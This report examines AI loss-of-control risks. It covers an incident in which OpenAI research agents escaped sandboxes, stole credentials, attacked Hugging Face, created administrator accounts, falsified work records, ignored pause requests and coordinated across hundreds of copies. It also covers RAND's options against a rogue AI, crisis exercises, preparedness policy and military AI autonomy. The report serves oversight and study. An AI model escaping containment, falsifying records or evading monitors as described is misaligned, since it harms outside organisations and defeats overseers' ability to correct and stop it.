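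To stop the agents, Hugging Face closed the weaknesses they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI ended the test runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and blocked the test from running again. It is unclear how far human action ended the attack on Hugging Face, because many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why.

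Checking what the agents had done took the longest. By 16 July, Hugging Face could say that its public models and software were clean, but it was still working out whether the agents had reached customers' data. OpenAI shut down the last known version of the research model's family ten days after the alert of 19 July. It also found that signing keys earlier agents had left behind helped later ones regain administrator access, which shows why ending a run is not enough. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's response, so their report does not independently confirm that the company had found everything.

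### The pauses that followed

Stopping the agents took few resources compared with OpenAI's response afterwards. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it moved staff to work on security and alignment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. The company wrote of "significant cost and delays to frontier research". On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

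In September another of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training all of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so the pause must have begun around 20 September, the date OpenAI gave for the incident. Those dates suggest that OpenAI decided to stop training within about a day, after failing to do so for weeks in the summer.

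OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, and the company repaired the weaknesses they had exploited. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a low standard for models that had worked on impossible tasks for days, because it does not rule out routes that take a lot of effort to exploit.

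The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its products, but as of 22 October they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

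Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions are some of the best evidence that people will act to preserve their control over AI, even when it costs them money. They came before any law required them, although government agreements followed. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI decided when to end each one. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, between its two pauses, and its researchers were soon working on GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer that feared losing its lead to a rival might be much less willing to stop for a year.

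### How hard the agents were to stop

Once OpenAI decided to act, the agents could do little to stop it because they ran on the company's hardware. Staff could end their runs, restrict access to the model's weights and block the test. Unlike the AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario, the agents had no headquarters that people would hesitate to attack. The incident therefore supports the claim that AI cannot overpower humanity now. It gives less support to Lee's confidence in sandboxes, because these agents hacked their way out of theirs.

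The agents were also unusually easy to find and stop. They sent tens of thousands of messages, overloaded a service that OpenAI's staff used, and described their plans in plain words. They set up spare accounts to avoid losing access, but OpenAI describes no attempt by any agent to copy its weights to another computer or to keep running after its test ended. An agent with a goal that extended beyond the test would have had reason to do both.

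Some of the agents' skills would still be useful to an AI trying to hide. Because the agents thought the scorer would read the records of their work, they did a lot of research into how to falsify those records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records they examined. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. It found little sign that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, but that may only be because the agents had no reason to.

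The agents' cooperation is also some evidence about whether AI systems would join forces against people. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another, divided up the work and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to help the group. This fits Karnofsky's guess that systems with very similar training might work together. But these agents were all trying to pass the same test, so they had little to disagree about.

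The agents were also divided. They got in each other's way and ignored one another's requests to pause. Some called the attack unethical and refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. This offers some hope that training can produce agents that hold back when others do not. But one agent stopped because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face's real systems would be wrong, then carried on when another agent told it to go ahead.

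OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, agrees but adds that it might be the last one. People learned about these agents because they were noisy and left a huge written record, and the next ones may not be noisy or leave such a record. Even though these agents were conspicuous and ran on OpenAI's own machines, the company took ten days after the alert to find the last version of the model family it was trying to shut down.

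## Stopping an AI that has spread: RAND's options and its crisis exercise

OpenAI stopped the agents behind the Hugging Face attack by ending programs on its own computers. If an AI had copied itself onto machines around the world, no single company could stop it this way, and governments might consider far more drastic measures. Michael Vermeer, a co-author of RAND's extinction study, assessed three such measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) and found that none was likely to work reliably. In a separate RAND exercise, officials and analysts role-played such a crisis, and the responses they favored depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack.

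### The emergency Vermeer had in mind

Vermeer assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is likely to cause a catastrophe. The AI may have some control over important systems and be able to run without human maintainers. In that case, people can no longer rely on its need for human labour to protect them.

RAND's paper examines three options for fighting a rogue AI that could in principle reach the whole world and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice. The United States could explode nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics, shut down the internet, or release specialised AI to fight the rogue one.

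Those two requirements rule out many simpler measures. Vermeer does not assess cutting power to particular data centres, dividing networks into sections so that an intruder cannot move between them, or trying to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, though he says such measures are probably critical to an overall strategy. He also leaves out microwave weapons and strikes on power stations or computing centres, which he thought would be difficult to use worldwide. His pessimism therefore concerns late action by one country, and does not imply that a rogue AI in a few known buildings would be hard to switch off.

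### Nuclear detonations at high altitude

A nuclear explosion at high altitude sends out an electromagnetic pulse. The first part, called E1, is extremely brief and produces high voltages in wires and circuits. A slower part, E3, can wreck power lines and other grid equipment. Vermeer's option relies on E1 to disable the AI's hardware, and he treats the damage from E3 mainly as collateral.

At its strongest, E1 reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. A one-centimetre antenna would then pick up

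V = E × L = 50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

which could permanently damage small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more. But a building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field tenfold, which would cut the voltage in this example to 50. Concrete and brick give less protection, though still a significant amount, and many modern devices can withstand some static electricity. The large data centres that the United States would most want to hit may be especially well shielded.

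A bigger bomb would not help much, because above a certain explosive power the field hardly gets any stronger. Exploding the bomb higher up spreads the pulse over more ground but weakens it. The strongest fields on the ground generally come from explosions less than 100 kilometres up. The pulse can then cover more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000, an area roughly the size of Iceland.

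Vermeer gives an extreme example in which a tenth of the world's land must receive a strong pulse. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so the number of detonations is

n = (0.1 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150

On the same assumptions, covering all the world's land would take about 1,500 detonations, and Vermeer estimates 50 to 100 for an area the size of the contiguous United States. Fewer would be needed if a weaker pulse were enough, and more if neighbouring pulses had to overlap to leave no gaps. The detonations could not all happen at once, because each one ionises the air, which needs an unknown time to recover before the next can work properly.

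Choosing the right tenth is also hard. Unless people know which data centres hold the AI, they cannot be sure that 150 pulses will reach every copy. If they do know, they can cut the power to those data centres, as Vermeer suggests, which would do far less damage than the pulses.

Vermeer argues that the option would be viable only if four assumptions held:

1. The pulse would damage or disrupt enough of the electronics on which the AI depends.
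2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons, and the means to deliver them to the right places.
3. The pulse would do more to stop the AI from achieving its goals than to stop humanity from surviving.
4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with a massive attack of their own.

Nobody can settle the first without setting off a real pulse. The second is easiest to satisfy when the targets are few and known, such as one country's data centres, and gentler measures would also work best in that case.

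The third assumption is the most relevant to the argument from human strength. The AI might have shielded robots or backup copies that survived the pulse, while people lost the computers, telephones and electricity they needed to fight it. Using nuclear weapons this way would then weaken people more than the AI.

As for the fourth, other governments would see American warheads exploding overhead and their own infrastructure failing. Unless they had been talking to Washington and believed its explanation, this would look to them like the start of a nuclear war, and even allies might retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, especially if the pulses had to cover the whole world.

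### Shutting down the internet

The aim of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer considers three methods, which governments could combine.

Governments could attack the system that directs internet traffic. The internet is made up of separate networks that use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks, known as Tier 1 providers, all withdrew these announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need control of nearly all of these providers at the same moment, and most of them are probably based outside the United States. Automatic monitoring might also detect the change and reverse it.

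The Domain Name System, which turns a website's name into a numerical address, is an easier target. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If these servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day, because many computers keep copies of the records. But an AI could store the numerical addresses and use them directly. Vermeer calls the system "a solution to a human problem", and losing it might hinder people much more than the AI.

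Governments could also disconnect the internet's physical links. More than 1,000 exchange points join networks, and companies operate or plan more than 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. By one estimate, 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. Traffic could still pass through satellites, connections within countries and the private cables of large technology companies. Cutting every link would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous international agreement.

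A partial shutdown might still give people more time to respond by forcing the AI to copy itself over slower links. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, copying them takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about nine days at 10 megabits per second. Copies already running elsewhere could continue to do harm.

Gaining this delay would seriously harm people, since banks, emergency services, factories and armed forces all use the internet. The shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from every machine and organise that work without the internet.

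### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised programs after the rogue AI has appeared. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power to leave less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue AI and delete it.

Both would have to break into computers and stay there, sometimes on machines the rogue AI was defending. Vermeer thinks developers could probably give them that skill, because the rogue AI would presumably have it already. The vermin would also have to change themselves quickly enough to survive the AI's countermeasures. A built-in off switch would help people clean up afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

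The main difficulty with a hunter/killer AI is keeping it under human control. Restrictions that make it obedient might also make it too weak to win. But people could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. The hunter/killer AI is the best-developed version of LeCun's hope that good AI will police bad AI. It depends on people still controlling most of the hardware, as they did during the Hugging Face attack but might not in Karnofsky's scenario.

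| Option | Feasibility | Damage to people | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude detonations | The weapons exist, but a global effect might take hundreds | Loss of power, communications and computing over huge areas, and a risk of nuclear war | Whether the pulse would disable shielded equipment |
| Internet shutdown | Needs control of organisations in many countries, or thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Severe disruption of essential services | Whether the AI could find other routes |
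| Specialised AI | A speculative concept | Less than the other two, unless people lose control of it | Whether it could beat the rogue AI and still obey people |

Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other two options. It is also the least suited to improvisation, because nobody would want to test a self-copying program for the first time during a catastrophe.

He suggests using the options in order, starting with specialised AI, then shutting down the internet, and keeping nuclear detonations as a last resort. The order matters because the later measures could disable the earlier ones. A hunter program could not reach infected machines if the internet were down, and the pulse from a nuclear detonation might destroy the data centres it was running on.

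### Why early action is so much easier

An AI in one data centre can probably be stopped by the owner, with a power switch and no help from another government. To show how quickly this could change, suppose that an AI starts in one data centre and the number of centres it occupies doubles every day. After t days it occupies

N(t) = 2^t

centres, or 8 after three days and 512 after nine. OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days to identify the agents behind the July attack. By then, people facing this imaginary AI would need hundreds of owners to act together, and any copy they missed could start the process again.

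Real spread might be much slower, because a large model needs suitable chips and defenders could search the limited number of places that have them. But the example shows why a response that works on the first day can be useless in the second week. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

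Acting early is hard because the evidence is usually weak. *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), an interview published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), applies Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly", to how people might lose control of AI. In the gradual stage, each incident may look like an ordinary fault, and people may see no need to act, as happened at OpenAI in June.

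Vermeer concludes that governments should make plans with one another before a crisis. Each could then act quickly on its own territory, which would do much less damage than a global measure imposed by the United States. Chatham House, a British policy institute, also recommends drafting treaties in advance and setting up private channels between governments, because leaders in a crisis have no time to negotiate from scratch.

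### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's role-play gives some idea of how American officials might behave under this pressure. *Infinite Potential* reports that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran the same scenario with four groups over two months in 2025. The researchers called it Robot Insurgency because the AI took over robots and drones as well as water and power systems.

Each session was designed to last two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players across the four groups, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the last group consisted entirely of officials.

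In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks in other countries. Nobody knew who was responsible. The players had to advise the president on how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

The second turn was set a week later. Autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through computer systems worldwide, and begun taking control of factories. They had not communicated with anyone, and their motives were unknown.

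The players' advice differed widely according to whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | What the players favoured | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and acting first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Locking down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Necessary partner |

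These responses were incompatible. If the president had sent forces towards Taiwan in the first week, getting China's help against the AI in the second would have been very hard. A wrong guess could therefore waste time and turn a necessary partner into an enemy.

The players suggested some steps that made sense whoever was to blame: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They were more willing to take aggressive and disruptive action if they could not tell whether more attacks were coming.

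All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. They did not know which machines were most at risk, or how to switch off some of them without switching off everything. Private companies owned the equipment and had imported some of it. The players had only the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors as a starting point for deciding which infrastructure to disconnect first.

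Every group wanted to counterattack once they knew that AI was responsible. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they were unsure how to carry out these ideas. Every group also wanted to cooperate with China and other countries. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks they would need to do so.

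The players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. In every group, some players wanted to keep developing AI because they expected to need it for defence. A rogue AI might therefore lead governments to speed up some AI development while trying to shut down other systems.

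Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn. That is weak evidence about what would happen, because the scenario assumed the AI's success. No player had to work out how the agents got past security, found enough computers or kept running, and nobody played the AI or the Chinese government. The exercise can't show how likely such a crisis is, or whether the players' plans would have worked.

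The finding about attribution is also partly a product of the design. The organisers withheld the attacker's identity and asked the players how to respond to the uncertainty, so naturally the players wanted to know who did it. But the conflict between their preferred responses came up in all four groups without anyone telling them about it. The slow attribution of the Hugging Face attack, nine months after the report appeared, provides some independent support.

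Role-play is better at revealing missing preparations. An official who recommends a shutdown but cannot say whom to call has found a problem, or at least an open question. Even for this purpose, the exercise had a limitation, because the players had no departments to consult and so may have been less informed than a real committee would be. Smith and colleagues planned to repeat the exercise with better attribution tools and more detailed plans, which would show more fairly how much each preparation helps.

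### What governments have prepared

People have written much more about preventing loss of control than about what to do afterwards. Gruetzemacher (2026), who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, says that very little work covers how to respond. He proposes a framework that includes containing the AI, neutralising the threat, and making infrastructure and institutions more resilient. An earlier proposal, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), listed loss of control as one of three risks the US government should prepare for.

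Somani and colleagues found that governments had no common definition of loss of control and that companies had no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They recommend that governments:

- agree on a definition and on signs that people are losing control;
- consider requiring companies to report serious incidents;
- protect employees who report dangers;
- share information, including about who has large amounts of computing power.

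They want developers to prepare rapid containment measures, decide in advance who must be told about an incident, and hold regular drills. Most of these steps would help while one company can still stop the AI. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes making it the priority to avoid strategic disaster however AI develops, partly by making the systems around it more resilient.

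China began planning before any of these RAND reports appeared. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security. An article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's publication The Strategist calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level. Chinese emergency law divides emergency work into prevention, warning, rescue and reconstruction. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has adopted the same four phases for AI emergencies.

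On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The agencies are NIST, which sets technical standards; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which helps defend American computer networks and infrastructure. They write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because of a recent executive order.

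National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practices. Developers should expect that agents will often find weaknesses in their controls, and build ways to block agents or shut them down quickly. If an agent exceeds its limits, they should stop it automatically, pause similar agents and preserve the evidence. Before restarting, they should check that their improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. They should also tell anyone whose systems the agent compromised.

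These measures would have been useful to OpenAI in July, but they do not address Vermeer's emergency because they assume that a developer still controls the computers its agents run on. They would not let a government remove an AI from machines in other countries.

The guidance also does little for organisations that an escaped agent attacks. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts about 30 reports by AI companies of unauthorised AI behaviour between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents affected an outsider. In one, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, and nobody detected it for 72 days. The executive has a commercial interest in better detection, but an organisation can hardly follow a response plan until it knows it has been attacked.

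NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on responding to computer security incidents. Participants at a workshop on the subject warned that agents might fail faster than people could react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If so, developers will have to let software stop some agents without waiting for human approval.

AI companies are making their own plans, as Curi (2026) reported for Axios in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. The scenarios include a rogue AI disrupting banks, communications, power or water, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it did not regard the scenarios as inevitable. Some of the planning is about how to educate Congress after a major incident, which would not help stop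 the AI.

Some American politicians want a legal power to order an AI shutdown. California published recommendations on 18 November 2026 that include such a power for emergencies. The next day, three members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would let the federal government stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Neither proposal was law by 23 November, and summaries of them did not specify what evidence would justify an order, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

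The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* opposes giving officials such powers without strict limits. It recommends requiring objective, verifiable findings before a governor can declare an AI emergency, and limiting how long the powers last. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several American states limited their governors' emergency powers only after the governors had used them. Pennsylvania's voters, for example, capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extended them.

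The danger of abuse is real, but verifying the evidence may take longer than an AI needs to spread. A government could reduce this conflict by allowing a very short shutdown on weaker evidence and requiring much stronger evidence to extend it. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts works similarly.

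## AI in the armed forces: whether the weapons stay under human command

A government that orders an AI shutdown may need soldiers to enforce it, so the argument from human strength depends on the soldiers and their weapons obeying. Weapons count as human power in this argument because people own them, but owning a weapon may not be enough to control it, because armed forces are giving AI a growing part in finding targets and fighting. The United States is a useful case because it spends more on its armed forces than any other country and publishes some of its rules on military AI.

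### What has to work before a weapon fires

To hit the right target with a missile, a warship needs sensors to find the target, communications to carry the data to the ship, software to identify and locate the target, and a commander to give the order. An AI that controlled only the software could hide a real attack or display a false one, and a loyal officer would then give the wrong order. Even the nuclear detonations that Vermeer considered as a last resort against a rogue AI would need a launch system that people still controlled.

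*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, argues that regulators should treat software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, just as a drone is. A rule that covered only drones could leave a human firing every weapon while software decided what each operator saw. The operators would then be in much the same position as the Amazon workers who pack whatever the software tells them to.

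### Where American forces use AI

The Pentagon says that its AI advises the people who make decisions. It has more than 300 AI projects under way. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of them. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the ten projects included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. Some were at an early stage, so the survey covers future equipment as well as equipment in use.

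The US military already uses commercial language models in operations. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, states that Anthropic supplied AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, adds that US forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. These reports are evidence that the military used the model, but not that the model chose any targets.

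Weapons that fire by themselves are much older than language models. Since 1980 the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles without an operator's order. Its task is narrow, since almost anything flying at a warship at the speed of a missile is a threat. Armed forces also use AI for logistics, as when the US Air Force predicts which aircraft parts will soon fail. These systems get less attention than armed drones, but aircraft need spare parts to keep flying.

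The Pentagon also uses AI to write software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. This protection is important because an AI that wrote flawed or malicious code could affect a weapon it never operated.

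Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants far more autonomous equipment. On 30 September 2026 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Hegseth named the effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle that an outnumbered English army won with the longbow.

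### Which decisions policy reserves for people

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. An autonomous weapon here is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons need an extra review by senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them, according to DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme.

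Breaking Defense quotes Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It also does not specify what counts as "appropriate", so a commander who approved a mission in advance might meet the standard even if nobody approved the individual shots. Campaigners want a stricter requirement of meaningful human control, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

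In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg reporters saw the new text, and NDTV carried their account. The doctrine describes a person initiating each action in current practice, and future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official's statement and the doctrine can both be true, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine also covers future systems.

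The same doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. The doctrine appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school beside an Iranian naval base. Several targeting experts hope more AI would help prevent such mistakes, for example by checking proposed targets against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review.

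In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), tells agencies to adopt AI faster. It also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning people can monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary.

That requirement depends on people monitoring the systems. The Pentagon's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI encourage real-time monitoring, but three of the ten officials in the GAO survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common these problems are. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions by February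 2026, KJZZ reports.

American leaders have made their clearest promises about nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them, so it covered the warnings a president receives as well as the launch. In November 2024, Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

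The current position is less clear. A framework that the Biden administration issued in October 2024 barred national security agencies from using AI to remove the human from those nuclear decisions. Trump's memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum that the framework accompanied, along with its "associated guidance", and the public text of Trump's memorandum does not mention nuclear launch. This omission doesn't show that anyone has given AI a role in launching weapons. The White House also ordered a classified annex, which may cover the subject, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

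### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first company to put a frontier model on classified government networks. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use" of the model, Claude, and Anthropic refused. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons.

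In March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal court in California overturned one designation in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

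The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree partly about which people should command the weapons. The Pentagon can reasonably object that voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, and that commanders cannot plan missions with software whose maker may forbid them. But the Pentagon's directive does not ban any weapon, so Anthropic's terms were one of the few firm limits on fully autonomous weapons. When the government excluded Anthropic over those terms, it also gave other suppliers a reason not to insist on similar limits.

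The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court still thought Anthropic could influence the model, because the company had trained it and could in theory send updates. A developer's training therefore affects what a military system does long after delivery. The Pentagon could object to Anthropic's restrictions because the company had announced them, but a developer can't warn the military about a flaw it hasn't noticed.

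### What the force could do with the AI switched off

Armed forces can depend on AI to very different degrees. One way to judge how much a force depends on AI is to ask what it could still do with the AI switched off.

| Kind of dependence | What people do | What the force could do without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | Decide and act | Fight with slower planning and less analysis |
| AI acts under supervision | Watch and intervene | Fight by hand, perhaps too slowly against fast attacks |
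| The force cannot fight without AI | Set the aims, but cannot take over the work | Little or nothing |

When AI only advises, people keep most of their power. If a model that summarised intelligence reports stopped working, analysts could read the reports themselves, as long as the force still had enough analysts and they were in practice. The order to remove Claude is the closest thing to a real test of this. It suggests that the Pentagon thought its forces could fight without one company's model, but also that removing the model might take months. The Pentagon could replace Claude with another company's AI, so the order did not test whether its forces could fight without any AI.

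When AI acts under supervision, people's control depends on how much time they have. If software proposes n targets an hour and k officers check them, each target gets

t = 60k / n

minutes of one officer's attention. With two officers and 120 targets an hour, that is one minute. If the software then proposes twice as many targets and the force hires no more officers, it is 30 seconds. The officers can still reject a target, but they have less and less chance of finding out why they should.

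During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both men on board. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the accident, the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They could have overruled the system, but they had little information from any other source. Switching off the automation would have prevented this mistake, but it might have left the battery unable to stop a real missile.

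Dependence on AI is most serious when nobody can take over from it. Suppose an army replaces 1,000 piloted drones with 50,000 autonomous ones and lets most of its pilots go. With the AI switched off, the army could fly fewer drones than before, even though it would own 50 times as many.

Such an army would also find it hard to act on a suspicion that its AI was misaligned. During a war, switching the AI off could mean losing to an enemy whose AI was still running, so commanders might leave it on despite their suspicion. A rogue AI would then have some of the protection that Karnofsky's headquarters would provide, because people would hesitate to attack it.

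An army could reach this point without anyone deciding to, by not replacing people who leave once the AI does their work. Trump's memorandum addresses a different danger by requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on. That makes sense as protection against a hostile supplier, but the public text does not require troops to be able to fight without the system.

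### Language models in simulated wars

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to play a national leader and rate from 0 to 100 how strongly it favoured an invasion or other military intervention. The five scenarios included a preemptive war and the defence of a partner country. Each listed seven facts, such as the chance of victory and expected civilian deaths, and each fact had two possible values, which gives 2^7 = 128 versions of each scenario, or 640 in all. Chupilkin ran each version 100 times and collected 64,000 answers.

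The average score was 34.9, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory by about 23. From those figures, the average would be about 59 when both were high and about 11 when both were low. International condemnation, military deaths, economic damage and civilian deaths each lowered the score by roughly 5 to 10 points, and civilian deaths had the smallest effect.

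Chupilkin found broadly similar priorities in several other models, but their average scores ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The choice of model could therefore matter more than the chance of victory. The White House wants agencies to adopt the newest models quickly and from several suppliers, so an upgrade could greatly change the advice officers receive even if the facts and policy stayed the same.

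The study shows little about the systems that armed forces actually use. The models were general-purpose products that are now old, and they read a short description and answered with a number. They had no intelligence reports to examine, no staff to question them and no responsibility for the result. A military system usually has a narrower task, such as sorting images, and its developers may have adapted it for that task. The study also does not show how often an officer would follow a model's advice.

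*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a newer simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis and responded to one another. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. These results are a good reason to test any system that advises commanders, but they don't reliably predict how a real war would go, because no real country was at stake.

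### Whether states will still need their soldiers

People could lose control of the armed forces even if every AI system did what its operators wanted. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states look after their people partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army. If rivalry between states pushes governments to use AI instead, they will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less bargaining power when they object.

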